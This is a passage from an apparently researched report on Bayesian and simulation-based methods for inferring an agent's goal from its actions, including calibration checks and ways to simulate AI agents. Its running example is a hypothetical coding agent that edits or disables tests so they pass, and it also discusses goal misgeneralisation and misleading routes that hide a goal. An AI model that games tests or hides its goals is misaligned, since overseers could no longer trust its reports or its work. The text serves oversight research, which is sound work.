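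The design of the summary network depends on whether the order of the trials matters. If it doesn't, the network can treat the trials as an unordered set, as *CogFormer* (Huang, Schumacher and colleagues, 2026) does for models of quick decisions. Order does matter in the arrow game, because earlier results affect later choices. Pan and colleagues give their network the trials in sequence, though they train it to estimate the hidden colours and values instead of a posterior over θ.

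NPE does almost all its computing before any real data arrive. The trained network then returns a posterior for each new person almost instantly, so the training time is shared among everyone whose data it analyses. This is called amortisation. *Neural Superstatistics for Bayesian Estimation of Dynamic Cognitive Models* (Schumacher, Köthe and colleagues, 2022) measured the time saved with 100 simulated people who each made 100 decisions, computing a new posterior after every decision. Stan, a standard program that works from a likelihood formula, needed 10,000 separate fits, which took more than a week on a desktop computer. The network took about eight hours to train and then fitted all the data almost at once. The two methods were almost equally accurate.

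The saving disappears if the researcher changes the model, because the network must be retrained. Psychologists often change their models, for instance to test whether an instruction affects one parameter or two. In *Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling* (2026), Huang, Schumacher and colleagues trained a single network on 192 million simulated data sets from three families of decision models. Training took about a day on one graphics processor, and the network covers 14.6 billion versions of the models. It is slightly less accurate than networks specialised for a single version. On one of the three families, its typical error was 0.054 on a normalised scale, against 0.046 for the specialised networks.

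### Mental speed in 1.2 million people

von Krause, Radev and Voss (2022), in *Mental speed is high until age 60*, relied on amortisation to study why people respond more slowly as they get older. They fitted a diffusion model, which treats a choice between two answers as a gradual build-up of noisy evidence. As *Divide-and-Conquer* (2026) sets it out, the evidence X begins somewhere between 0 and a, and changes over time according to

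dX = v dt + dW

where dW is random noise. The person gives one answer when X reaches a and the other when it reaches 0. The drift rate v is the speed at which they take in information. The distance a between the boundaries represents their caution, since a wider gap requires more evidence. A third parameter, non-decision time, covers everything else, such as seeing the stimulus and pressing the key.

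All three can make a person slow, but they affect the responses differently. A low drift rate also produces more errors, while caution produces fewer. A longer non-decision time delays every response equally without affecting accuracy. Caution is the part of the model closest to a goal, because it reflects how much the person values being right over being quick.

The data came from almost 1.2 million people who took an online test of implicit racial bias, in which they sorted words and pictures into two categories. The researchers were not studying bias and treated the test as an ordinary decision task. Kara-Yakoubian (2022), in *Mental speed doesn't begin to decline until as late as age 60*, a news report on the study, describes 120 trials per person, in an easier and a harder condition, with participants aged 10 to 80. The basic diffusion model has a likelihood formula, so the difficulty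 was the number of people. In their own account, *Mental speed across the life-span*, the researchers estimate that standard methods would have taken well over a year, so they used neural networks in BayesFlow.

Responses were fastest, on average, at about age 20 and slowed from then on. But the drift rate kept rising until about 30, stayed high through middle age and fell noticeably only after 60. Non-decision time increased from early adulthood, and so did caution, at least in the harder condition. For most of adult life, then, people seem to respond more slowly because they want more evidence and take longer to see and move, even though they process information as fast as before. The researchers note that they compared people of different ages rather than following the same people over time, that they used only one task, and that their conclusion is only as reliable as the diffusion model.

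### Costs, noise and mistaken beliefs

Suppose someone throws a bean bag at a target and it lands short. They may have misjudged the distance, thrown badly or wanted to save effort. Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Decision-Making Using Neural Amortized Bayesian Actors*, try to separate these explanations. Their simulated thrower gets a noisy impression m of the distance s, combines it with a prior belief about where targets tend to be, and aims at the point a* with the lowest expected cost:

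a* = argminₐ E[ℓ(r, s) | m, a]

Here r is where the bag lands, which varies around the aim, and ℓ is the cost of landing at r when the target is at s. The basic model's four parameters are the mean and spread of the prior belief, the perceptual noise and the motor noise. A cost function can add others, such as one that sets how much worse overshooting is than undershooting.

For most cost functions a* has no formula, so Straub and colleagues trained a network to find it, using the thrower's expected cost as the loss. Unlike the network in NPE, which amortises the researcher's inference, this one amortises the thrower's decision. Because the trained network computes a* quickly, the likelihood is tractable and a conventional sampling method can produce the posterior. Training took 10 minutes, and drawing 20,000 posterior samples for 60 throws took 10 seconds.

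In a case that can be solved exactly, the method recovered the parameters of 100 simulated throwers as well as the exact solution did. Even then, Straub and colleagues had to fix the perceptual noise at its true value, because they couldn't distinguish it from the spread of the prior belief using the data. They also had trouble separating beliefs from costs, because a thrower who expects near targets and one who dislikes overshooting both tend to throw short. In a simulation with a cost for effort, it helped to make the target harder to see on some trials, because poor visibility makes people lean more on their prior belief but doesn't change their costs. With 45 trials at each of two levels of visibility, the posterior separated belief from cost much better than with 90 trials at either level alone.

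They also compared seven cost functions on data from real people, who threw bean bags, slid a simulated puck or produced a set amount of force. Results were mixed for the three example participants. The bean-bag thrower's data slightly favoured a cost function that treats overshooting and undershooting differently. The puck data didn't distinguish between the cost functions. In the force task, a cost function combining error and effort fitted best, but the participant's inferred prior belief depended heavily on the assumed cost function.

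Inverse rational control allows for subjects who are wrong about how the task works. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Kwon, Schrater and colleagues, 2020) applies it to a virtual-reality game for animals. A "firefly" flashes briefly on the ground, and the animal has to steer to where it was and stop, judging its own movement from the texture of the ground. An animal that overestimates its speed will stop too soon, which is a mistake in the real game but the best choice given what the animal believes about its speed. An observer who assumed that the animal knew its speed would have to explain the early stops some other way, perhaps as a dislike of effort.

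Kwon and colleagues therefore let θ describe both the subject's rewards and its beliefs about the task. They train one network to play well under every θ in a wide range, then search for the θ that makes the recorded movements most probable, averaging over the sensations that the observer can't see. The result is a single best estimate, not a posterior. On a simulated player with known parameters, 500 fireflies were enough to recover its rewards and mistaken beliefs closely. That is encouraging, but the method assumes that the subject acts optimally given its beliefs, which was true of the simulated player and may not be true of a real animal.

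### What makes the method work for people

Cognitive models tend to have few parameters, which makes them easier to fit by simulation. Pan and colleagues put the typical number of variables below ten, and even the "full" diffusion model has only seven parameters, according to *Bayesian Inference for Evidence Accumulation Models with Regressors* (2023). Suppose a simulation resembles the real data only if every parameter falls in the right tenth of its range. Then one random draw in a thousand matches with three parameters, one in ten million with seven, and one in 10²⁰ with twenty. NPE doesn't discard the draws that fail to match, but its training data still have to cover the range of plausible parameters. A cognitive model often runs in milliseconds, so these data can be generated quickly.

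Experiments have also tested whether parameters measure what their names suggest, such as "caution". *Validation and Comparison of Non-Stationary Cognitive Models* (2024) describes an experiment that varied the difficulty of a task and told participants to favour either speed or accuracy. The estimated drift rate fell as the task became harder, and the boundary shifted with the instructions, as the researchers had predicted. These results are better evidence of what the parameters mean than a close fit is, since a model can fit well even when its parameters measure something else.

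The simulator must also reproduce the main patterns in human data. The simple diffusion model fails to explain how fast people's wrong answers are compared with their right ones. Psychologists therefore let its drift rate, starting point and non-decision time vary from trial to trial, which gives the full model seven parameters. Some misfit usually remains. When Huang and colleagues applied their 14.6-billion-version network to real experiments, its predicted response times were off by about 15 milliseconds in one task and 110 in another. Kühmichel and colleagues warn that if real data look unlike anything in the training simulations, the network's output may not be the posterior of any model.

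Finally, researchers can simulate subjects with known parameters and see whether the method recovers them. If it does, the method would work on people who behave like the simulator. Huang and colleagues tried this with a model in which people pay less attention to the option they aren't looking at. Neither of two networks could reliably recover the parameter for how much less, though both recovered the others, so the simulated experiment evidently can't measure it. A psychologist who finds this out before recruiting anyone can still change the design, as Straub and colleagues did by varying how well the thrower could see the target.

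## How to test a computed posterior on simulated data

In practice, training never quite produces the exact posterior, so a network's output can be wrong even when the simulator describes the agents perfectly. Delaunoy (2024), in *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference*, gives the usual causes: too few simulations, a network too inflexible to represent the posterior, or training that settles on a poor solution. Researchers can't detect such an error from a real agent's log, because nobody knows the agent's goal. In a simulation, they set the goal themselves and can compare it with the network's output.

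### Ranking the true value among posterior draws

Simulation-based calibration, which Talts and colleagues introduced in 2018, repeats this comparison many times. The researcher draws a parameter value θ* from the prior and runs the simulator with it to produce data x*. They give x* to the method under test, draw 99 values from the posterior it returns, and count how many are smaller than θ*. This count, the rank of the true value, can be anything from 0 to 99. After about a thousand repetitions, each with a new θ*, they plot a histogram of the ranks. If the method's posteriors are exact, all 100 ranks are equally likely and the histogram is roughly flat.

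The ABC example shows why. Among the simulated coding agents that made exactly six repairs, the share pursuing a working program (W) rather than passing tests (T) matched the exact posterior probability of W. The true goal of an agent picked at random from this group is therefore a draw from the exact posterior. In the same way, θ* is always a draw from the exact posterior for x*. If the method's posterior is also exact, θ* and the 99 other values are 100 draws from the same distribution, so θ* is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest.

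The shape of an uneven histogram shows how the computed posteriors are wrong. Suppose the exact posterior is a bell curve, and the method gets its centre right but halves its standard deviation. The true value then often lies beyond most of the draws, so about 26 per cent of the ranks fall in the lowest tenth and another 26 per cent in the highest, instead of 10 per cent in each. This U shape indicates overconfidence. A hump in the middle indicates posteriors that are too wide, and a slope indicates posteriors that are too high or too low.

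Delaunoy tested four methods that inferred the strength of gravity and a feather's drag from its simulated fall times. Each method trained on the same 10,000 simulations. A rank requires a single number, so Delaunoy ranked the product of the two parameters, in 1,000 test cases with 100 posterior draws each. If the posterior from neural posterior estimation (NPE) were exact, ranks as uneven as its ranks would occur about three times in 100,000. Two other methods also failed; the corresponding probabilities were just under one in a hundred. Only neural ratio estimation (NRE) passed. NRE trains a classifier to distinguish parameters paired with their own data from parameters paired with data simulated from other parameters, and converts the classifier's output into a posterior.

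NPE nevertheless gave the true parameters a higher average log density than NRE did (1.55 against 0.90), so its posteriors were closer to the exact ones overall. The rank test shows how clearly an error stands out, not how large it is. Ranking the product also can't reveal an error in how a method divides that product between gravity and drag.

### Expected coverage

A credible region is a set of parameter values that holds a stated share of the posterior, and researchers usually take the smallest such set. If a method's 90 per cent regions are right, they should contain the true value in 90 per cent of simulated cases. The actual share is the expected coverage:

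coverage = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[θᵢ* ∈ R(xᵢ)]

Here R(xᵢ) is the region the method computes from the i-th simulated data set, and the bracket equals 1 if the true value lies in that region and 0 otherwise. At the 90 per cent level, the bell curve with half the correct standard deviation covers the true value only 59 per cent of the time, while the one with double the correct standard deviation covers it 99.9 per cent of the time. Researchers usually repeat the calculation for levels from 5 to 95 per cent, because a method can be right at one level and wrong at another.

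Delaunoy shows that this is a rank test that orders the draws by their posterior density rather than by size. The true value lies inside the 90 per cent region when at least a tenth of the draws have a lower density than it does.

Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021), in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, call a method conservative if its coverage is at least the stated level. They argue that scientists should prefer errors in this direction, because wrongly excluding a plausible value can misdirect research, while failing to exclude an implausible one does much less harm. This argument partly applies to the coding agent. A user who wrongly rules out T stops checking for edited tests, while one who leaves T open only reads more logs. But very wide regions give little help to a user who has to decide whether to keep using the agent.

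### A posterior that ignores the data

An observer could pass both tests without looking at any data by returning the prior every time. The true value θ* and the posterior draws would then all come from the prior, so the ranks would be uniform and the 90 per cent regions would contain θ* 90 per cent of the time. For the coding agents, this observer would report a 50 per cent probability of W whatever was in the log, and half of the agents would be pursuing W.

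A test of calibration therefore needs to be paired with a test of sharpness, which is how much the posterior narrows down the answer. The usual measure of sharpness is the average log probability that the method gives to the true parameters. For simulated coding agents with eight tasks and β = 1, Bayes' rule scores −0.20, and the observer who always reports 50 per cent scores −0.69. Both are perfectly calibrated, and the difference of 0.49 comes from using the record of the agents' actions. Hermans and colleagues recommend reporting this difference, the expected information gain, alongside coverage.

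A newer rank test called TARP orders the draws by their distance from a random reference point. Delaunoy reports a proof that, with unlimited simulations, uniform ranks in this test imply an exact posterior. This holds only if the reference points depend on the data. Otherwise, a posterior equal to the prior also passes.

### Testing the posterior for one observation

Expected coverage is an average, so errors can cancel. Suppose a method's 90 per cent regions contain the truth for 80 per cent of agents that often edit tests and for all agents that rarely do. If the two groups are equally large, expected coverage is exactly 90 per cent. But an investigator with a single log containing many test edits would be relying on a region that is too small.

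With eight tasks and only a count of repairs, the investigator could simulate many agents and look at those whose count matches. Detailed logs almost never match, so local tests train a classifier to generalise from similar cases. Delaunoy describes one such test, L-C2ST, by Linhart, Gramfort and Rodrigues. It builds on an older test that trains a classifier to distinguish between draws from the computed posterior and draws from the exact one. If the two posteriors are the same, even the best classifier is right only half the time. Nobody has the exact posterior outside toy problems, but every simulation supplies one draw from it, θ*.

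L-C2ST trains a classifier to distinguish data paired with their true parameters from data paired with draws from the computed posterior. The researcher then gives the trained classifier the log of interest, paired with many draws from the computed posterior for that log. Outputs near 0.5 mean that the classifier can't distinguish these draws from true parameters. To decide how far from 0.5 is too far, the researcher retrains the classifier on shuffled labels, so that any departure from 0.5 is due to chance.

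A clear failure means the classifier detected a real difference. A pass is weaker evidence, because the classifier may have been too crude or trained on too few simulated logs like this one.

### Seven methods, all sometimes overconfident

Hermans and colleagues used coverage to compare seven methods of simulation-based inference, including NPE, NRE and two versions of ABC. Their seven test problems ranged from an artificial exercise to inferring the masses of two colliding black holes from gravitational waves. They varied the number of simulations from 1,024 to 131,072. Every method produced credible regions that were too small on at least one problem. Overconfidence tended to be worse with fewer simulations, but using many simulations did not guarantee that a method would avoid it.

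In the coding-agent example, a looser tolerance made ABC more cautious. Hermans and colleagues found that a loose tolerance can also make ABC overconfident, because accepting less similar simulations can move the posterior to the wrong place.

Amortised methods were generally less overconfident than single-use methods, which compute a posterior for just one data set. Some single-use methods work in rounds and use each provisional posterior to decide where to simulate next. If an early round wrongly excludes some values, later rounds may never simulate there, leaving the mistake uncorrected. Single-use methods are also much harder to check. Hermans and colleagues could test an amortised network on at least 5,000 fresh simulations without retraining it. For the others, they had to repeat the whole inference for each of 300 data sets, and two of the seven problems required too much computation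 to attempt. Evaluating an amortised method took about 200 days of processor time, compared with 2,800 for the others. With 300 data sets, the estimated coverage of a correct 90 per cent region has a standard error of 1.7 percentage points, so the test can miss small errors.

Hermans and colleagues trained five networks on the same simulations from different random starting points and averaged their posteriors. This ensemble consistently had higher coverage than a typical single network, and in one problem where they varied the ensemble's size, larger ensembles had higher coverage still. This is probably because the networks' posteriors differ most where the simulations constrain them least, and the average of several narrow curves in slightly different places is wider than any one of them. Some ensembles were still overconfident, and when each network trained on a different random resample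 of the simulations, averaging did not always raise coverage.

The researcher can also relabel the regions. For the bell curve that is half as wide as it should be, the region that holds 99.9 per cent of the computed posterior contains the truth 90 per cent of the time, so it can be reported as a 90 per cent region. This makes the stated percentage right on average, but doesn't correct the errors for particular data sets.

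### Training networks to be more cautious

Delaunoy's thesis collects later attempts to prevent overconfidence during training. One of these, balancing, started with NRE. Its classifier outputs a number d between 0 and 1, which should be high when the parameters belong with the data and low when they don't. The ideal classifier satisfies

average d over matching pairs + average d over mismatched pairs = 1

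Delaunoy and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss when the sum differs from 1. They prove that a classifier whose sum is 1 is, in a certain average sense, no more confident than the ideal classifier. The ideal classifier's sum is also 1, so the penalty doesn't rule it out.

On six problems, with between 1,024 and 131,072 simulations, ordinary NRE was often overconfident, while balanced NRE was always conservative. Balancing made the posterior less informative when simulations were scarce, but this loss shrank as their number grew. On one problem with 1,024 simulations, a penalty ten or more times the recommended strength pushed the posterior back to the prior, which would pass a coverage test but be useless. A balanced version of NPE was conservative on most of five problems, but on one of them every method was overconfident, balanced or not. The proof concerns averages, so it doesn't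 guarantee anything about a single posterior.

Balancing works less well with very few simulations. For that case, Delaunoy and colleagues use Bayesian neural networks, which treat the network's weights as uncertain and average the posteriors of many plausible networks. They choose the starting distribution over weights so that, before training, the average is close to the prior over parameters and therefore calibrated. This method also reduced overconfidence.

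Delaunoy notes that many applied papers now report expected coverage, but most of those that find overconfidence do not change their method.

### A direct test for goal inference

The problems in these benchmarks come mostly from physics and biology, and have at most a few parameters. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ran a similar check on inferred rewards. They generated 100 random 8 × 8 grids and drew a reward for each square from a bell curve with mean −1 and standard deviation 3. In each grid, a simulated expert that followed the Boltzmann rule with β = 2 gave five demonstrations of five steps each. The observer knew the rules of the grid and the value of β, used the same bell curve as its prior, and had to infer 64 rewards from 25 actions.

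Bajgar and colleagues used ValueWalk, a slow sampling method, to draw 5,000 reward functions from the posterior for each grid, and compared two fast approximations with these samples. AVRIL, an earlier method, computes a mean and a spread for each reward but only a single best estimate of the Q values. Their own method, QVIRL, fits a bell-shaped distribution over all the Q values together and converts it into a distribution over rewards. This conversion only requires rearranging the equation for Q, whereas computing Q values from rewards requires solving the whole decision problem.

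| | ValueWalk (reference) | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards inside 90% intervals | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| Expert's action probabilities inside 90% intervals | 91.0% | 91.3% | 72.7% |
| Log density of the true reward | −2.43 | −2.44 | −7.57 |
| Distance from the reference posterior over rewards | 0 | 0.486 | 1.704 |
| Distance from the reference's predicted policy | 0 | 0.207 | 0.250 |

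AVRIL's 90 per cent intervals contained the true reward only about half the time. All three methods used the same correct model of the expert, so the error comes from AVRIL's approximation. AVRIL relies on a single estimate of the Q values, which leaves out the uncertainty about which policy is best and makes its intervals too narrow. Bad tuning doesn't explain the result, because Bajgar and colleagues had already tuned the setting that controls how tightly the rewards must agree with the Q values. They chose the value that brought AVRIL closest to the reference on ten other grids.

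That setting also shows why coverage is not enough. In a separate 3 × 3 grid, a value of 0.5 shrank the posterior almost to a point in eight of the nine squares, while 0.1 left it close to the prior. In a coverage test over many grids, 0.5 would fail and 0.1 would pass, even though AVRIL learns almost nothing at 0.1.

QVIRL's intervals were as well calibrated as the reference's, whose 88.8 per cent coverage is slightly below target, and the two log densities were almost the same. If these densities are averages per square, as their size suggests, the prior alone would have scored about −2.52. AVRIL scored far lower than that. Even the reference scored only a little higher, which is understandable because the expert visited at most 25 of the 64 squares.

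The demonstrations revealed little, but what they revealed was still useful for planning. Bajgar and colleagues planned a policy from each method's average inferred reward and scored it on a scale where random behaviour earns 0 and the best policy earns 100. ValueWalk's policy earned 75, QVIRL's 71 and AVRIL's −22. QVIRL is therefore a good approximation for planning, although its predictions of the expert's actions were not much closer to the reference's than AVRIL's were. Each interval also covers only one square, so all the intervals could be right while the posterior is wrong about which of two squares the expert prefers. That comparison is often what matters when inferring a goal.

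### Agents outside the simulator

All of these tests draw parameters from the assumed prior and data from the assumed simulator. Passing the rank and coverage tests therefore shows only that the computation is correct on average, in the respects they measure, for agents that come from that prior and behave as that simulator does. Hermans and colleagues state this limit. They assume that the simulator is accurate and treat any gap between it and reality as a separate problem. The gridworld test relies on the same assumption, since the expert followed the Boltzmann rule with the β that the observer used.

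A network trained well on simulated coding agents with even prior odds and β = 1 would pass the test whether or not real agents are like that, because the test uses only simulated agents. If real agents chose more erratically, or if few of them pursued W, the network's 0.98 probability of W after six repairs and two edits would be far too high.

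## Building a simulator of an AI agent

A psychologist who uses simulation-based inference (SBI) usually starts from an existing cognitive model. An observer of an AI agent has no such model, and must build something that turns a candidate goal into behaviour. The rest of the method carries over with little change:

1. Choose the candidate goals, any other unknowns, such as the precision β, and a prior over all of them.
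2. Build a simulator that takes one setting of these unknowns and acts as an agent with that setting would.
3. Draw thousands of settings from the prior, run the simulator on the tasks the real agent faced, and store each log with the setting that produced it.
4. Compress each log into a fixed number of values.
5. Train a network on the stored pairs to return a posterior, as in neural posterior estimation (NPE).
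6. Check the network on fresh simulations, then give it the real agent's log.

The steps from the third onward follow the ordinary workflow that Deistler and colleagues recommend. Most of the difficulty is in the first two steps.

### Candidate goals and their prior

The network can assign probability only to goals on the simulator's list. If it is trained only on agents that pursue a working program (W) or passing tests (T), it will divide all its probability between those two, even if the real agent is trying to finish before a time limit. The mix of simulated agents also sets the prior, so if nine in ten pursue W, the network learns a prior of 0.9 for W.

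The prior is harder to choose when the goals are open-ended. Zandonati and colleagues, whose robot infers household tasks as short programs, point out that many programs can describe the same demonstration, so the search needs a prior to choose among them. They want the prior to reflect common sense about what people try to achieve, but that may be a poor guide to what a trained network pursues.

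Goals such as W and T are labels, while β can take any value in a range. Standard NPE networks return smooth curves, which can't represent a label. Boelts, Schröder and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed neural posterior estimation for simulators with discrete and continuous parameters*, therefore split the posterior in two. For the coding agent this gives

p(goal, β | log) = p(goal | log) × p(β | goal, log)

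One network is a classifier that outputs the probability of each goal. The other takes the log and a goal and outputs a probability curve over β. To sample from the whole posterior, the computer draws a goal using the classifier's probabilities, then draws a β from the curve for that goal.

The second network must take the goal as an input because the plausible values of β depend on it. For the log with six repairs and two edits, if β is 0.25, 1 or 2 with equal prior probability, P(W) is 0.91, as before. If the agent is pursuing W, the most probable β is 1, with probability 0.47. If it is pursuing T, β is 0.25 with probability 0.92, because an agent that takes the worse option six times out of eight is probably very erratic.

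In a toy problem with a known answer, Boelts and colleagues needed only about 1,000 simulations before a classifier could barely distinguish their posterior from the exact one. They also had to adapt the calibration tests, because labels can't be ranked. They grouped simulated cases by the probability the network assigned to its most likely label, then compared that probability with how often the label was correct. For example, a network that assigns its most likely goal a probability of 0.98 in 500 cases and is right in 475 is overconfident by 0.03. Even a perfectly calibrated network would show small gaps by chance, so they calculated how large those gaps would be.

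### A trial with simulated pedestrians

Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, ran a similar pipeline on simulated pedestrians. Each pedestrian has fixed preferences among 24 places in six categories, and may wrongly believe that some places are closed. On each walk it picks a category, then picks a place in that category that it believes is open, and takes a nearly shortest path. The simulator sets the preferences and beliefs, so the training data include their true values. They trained the network on 2,040 walks by 15 pedestrians, and it used each pedestrian's earlier walks to help interpret the current one.

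Doering and colleagues compared the network with a formula that combines the pedestrian's past destinations with a Boltzmann likelihood for each step. Halfway through a walk, the network predicted the right destination 36 per cent of the time and the formula 35 per cent. By the end of the walk, the network was right 56 per cent of the time and the formula 93 per cent.

A complete walk ends at the destination, so this should have been easy for the network. It struggled partly because it compresses a walk by averaging over all the positions, which dilutes the last one. Compressing a coding agent's log in the same way could hide one command that disables the tests among thousands of harmless ones. But keeping more of the log isn't always better. In every environment tested in *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025), a simplified network with fewer parameters outperformed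 one that took in the whole trajectory.

### A planner with a few error parameters

The simulator closest to a cognitive model is a planner. It takes a goal, the rules of the world, and a few numbers, such as β, that describe how the agent errs. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) sets out the steps for an agent that can't see everything. The simulator first draws a goal and a starting state. The agent then forms a belief from what it observes, estimates the cost of the best plan that begins with each available action, and chooses an action by the Boltzmann rule. The world changes, and the agent repeats these steps from its next observation.

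This produces a simulated log and the probability of every action in it. If the list of goals is short and nothing is hidden, the observer can put those probabilities directly into Bayes' rule and skip the network. If parts of the world are hidden, the observer must also sum over the possible states of the world.

The error parameters can describe more than one kind of mistake. Zandonati and colleagues apply the Boltzmann rule twice, once to the choice of plan and once to its execution:

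p(movement | goal) = Σ p(movement | plan) × p(plan | goal)

The sum runs over all the plans that could serve the goal. This lets the method distinguish a demonstrator who chooses a sensible plan but fumbles a grasp from one who carries out a bad plan neatly. There are usually infinitely many plans, so Zandonati and colleagues use an approximation that runs quickly on graphics processors.

Planning takes most of the computation. With 20 candidate goals and a log of 50 actions, the observer may have to solve 1,000 planning problems. The computation grows exponentially when agents reason about what other agents think of them. In *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Jha, Le and colleagues (2024) trained networks to propose a few likely goals, so the planner had fewer to consider. This greatly reduced the computation and left accuracy about the same.

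A planner fails when the agent doesn't choose actions the way the planner assumes. Doering and colleagues note, for example, that a pedestrian's path would no longer indicate its goal if it took a deliberately misleading route. A planner also fails when nobody can write down the rules of the world, which is the bigger obstacle for a coding agent. To judge how useful an edit to a file is, the planner has to predict what the tests will do and whether the remaining work can succeed. That takes about as much skill as the task itself, so a planner that could simulate a coding agent would have to be a coding agent too.

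### Agents trained on known rewards

The observer can instead train a population of agents. Each training run takes a reward function, a training environment, a learning algorithm and a random seed, and produces a policy that can run on new tasks. These agents needn't follow the Boltzmann rule, and they may share habits and blind spots with the real agent that no planner would have. But training them takes a lot of compute. *CoinRun* (2023) describes training an agent on 100,000 levels of a video game for 200 million time steps, and NPE may need thousands of different agents.

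Labelling the logs is a more serious problem. Training NPE requires knowing which goal produced each log, but the observer knows only which reward the agent was trained on. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that the two can differ. In its main example, an agent is trained to run and jump past obstacles to reach a coin, which earns the only reward. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, as competently as before. This is goal misgeneralisation: the agent keeps its skills in new situations but pursues something other than what it was trained for. If the observer labelled this agent's logs "wants the coin", the posterior network would learn to associate running past coins with wanting them.

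An agent can be labelled with the wrong goal and still often achieve it. In *CoinRun*, a similar agent did not seek out the randomly placed coin, and kept moving right after passing it, but still got it in 59.13 per cent of levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent, and the paper suggests that the trained agent may have done better only because it was better at avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck.

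Ordinary training does little to stop an agent from learning a substitute for the true goal when the two rarely conflict. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that a policy that pursues the substitute is close to optimal if situations that separate the two goals are rare enough in training. If the coin is away from the end in one level in a thousand, an agent that always runs to the end loses at most a thousandth of the available reward. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes the same risk for any training environment that is ambiguous between two goals.

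In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with the coin placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level later found it anywhere in the level. An observer could vary the simulated agents' training in the same way and trust their goal labels more, at least for the substitute goals somebody had thought of. But if the real agent's training was less varied, the simulated agents would be a poor model of that agent.

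### Labelling agents by what they do

Another option is to label each agent by its behaviour after training instead of by its training reward. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 298 agents to reach coloured shapes in small mazes, in one or two stages of three million steps. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, running 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs.

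A model of the 108 agents trained without distracting objects gave each object a score and used the Boltzmann rule to predict the choice between two objects. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more popular object in 89.73 per cent of the rest. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences over objects they had never seen together, although nothing in training required this. The scores could serve as labels, but using them would bring back the Boltzmann rule, which training a population of agents was supposed to make unnecessary.

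Brown and Young also predict the preferences from the training history alone. Their model gives each colour and shape a hidden number, collected in a list w, and values an object at

v = φ · Sw

Here φ represents the object's features, and the matrix S determines how readily agents learn about each feature and how much they confuse one feature with another. In the model, training on an object changes w until that object's value reaches a fixed level.

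Suppose that S treats all features alike, every feature starts at zero and the fixed level is 1. Training on a red cross gives red and cross ½ each. If the agent then trains on a red ring, the object already has a value of ½ because it is red, so red and ring split the missing ½. Red ends at ¾, cross at ½ and ring at ¼. The agent now values the red cross at 1¼ and the red ring, its latest training goal, at only 1, so labelling the agent by its latest reward would be a mistake. In the real agents too, features from the first stage tended to keep some of their value, and a feature common to both stages tended to limit how much value the new one gained.

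The model was fitted only to agents with one stage of training, but it predicted the preferences of agents with two stages better than the simpler alternatives did. A version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so order mattered less than the example suggests. An observer who knows how a real agent was trained could use such a model to set the prior over its goals. So far, the model covers only one network design in one kind of maze. Each training setup was run with only one random seed, so the experiment doesn't directly measure how much agents with identical training differ, and a prior needs to reflect that variation.

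*Machine Theory of Mind* (2018) trains a network on the past behaviour of many agents to predict what each will do next, without using labels or requiring the network to infer the agents' rewards. This may be enough to forecast behaviour, but it doesn't give a probability for each goal.

### A language model as the likelihood

A language model can replace the planner when the agent's world is easier to describe than to formalise. The observer can tell the model to pursue a candidate goal and record what it does, which produces logs for NPE. Or the observer can describe a situation and ask the model how likely an agent with that goal is to take each action, which gives a likelihood for Bayes' rule.

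*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) tested the second approach with a simulated diner. The diner passes an open Chinese restaurant, walks on until it can see that the Japanese one is closed, and goes back for Chinese food. A Mexican restaurant is also open, so the diner probably prefers Japanese food, then Chinese, then Mexican. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote 20 candidate preferences, which all started with equal probability. For each candidate, it then estimated the probability of every possible move, and Bayes' rule turned these estimates into a posterior.

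The combined method gave the natural conclusion a probability of 48.4 per cent. GPT-4o gave it only 1.2 per cent when asked for the posterior directly, and only 11.9 per cent when asked to reason step by step. When the Japanese restaurant was open and the diner turned back anyway, the combined method correctly lowered the probability to 0.3 per cent.

In a second study with ten routes, the combined method's posteriors correlated at 0.94 with an exact Bayesian calculation when GPT-4o supplied the likelihoods. With each of six other models, the correlation was 0.55 or more. Posteriors that the models gave directly did not correlate significantly with the exact ones. The exact calculation relies on its own assumptions about diners, so these correlations measure agreement with a planner rather than accuracy about real agents. On a benchmark about people searching for things in an apartment, the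 method answered 67.5 per cent of the goal questions correctly, compared with 34.0 per cent for GPT-4 alone and 74.0 per cent for human participants. Its lowest score was 46.6 per cent, on questions where the person had a false belief.

These tests mostly offered a fixed set of actions. A coding agent can type any command, so a language model's list of likely actions may not include the one the agent typed. For open-ended actions, Gelpí and colleagues have the model propose six likely actions and weight each by how closely its wording resembles what the agent did. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) similarly generates likely actions for each goal and compares them with the person's actual actions, which avoids having to plan for every goal. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) uses the language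 model as a policy and scores how likely the observed actions are under each goal.

This takes roughly one model call per goal per action, or 1,000 calls for 20 goals and 50 actions. Gelpí and colleagues warn that the proposed goals and actions may be biased or stereotyped. The estimates are probably also based more on writing about people than on records of AI agents. A model that is instead told to pursue a goal may not fully comply. For example, a model trained not to cheat might keep repairing programs when told only to pass the tests. The instruction would then be as unreliable a label of its goal as a training reward.

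### Asking for the posterior directly

It takes much less work to show a language model the whole log and ask which goal the agent has. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four standard planning domains, including stacking blocks and delivering packages. Each model received the rules, the candidate goals and some of the agent's actions, and had to give every goal a probability. The paper compared the models with a program that finds each goal's landmarks, which are the actions every plan for that goal must contain, and picks the goal with the largest share of its landmarks in the log. An answer counted as correct if the true goal came first or tied for first.

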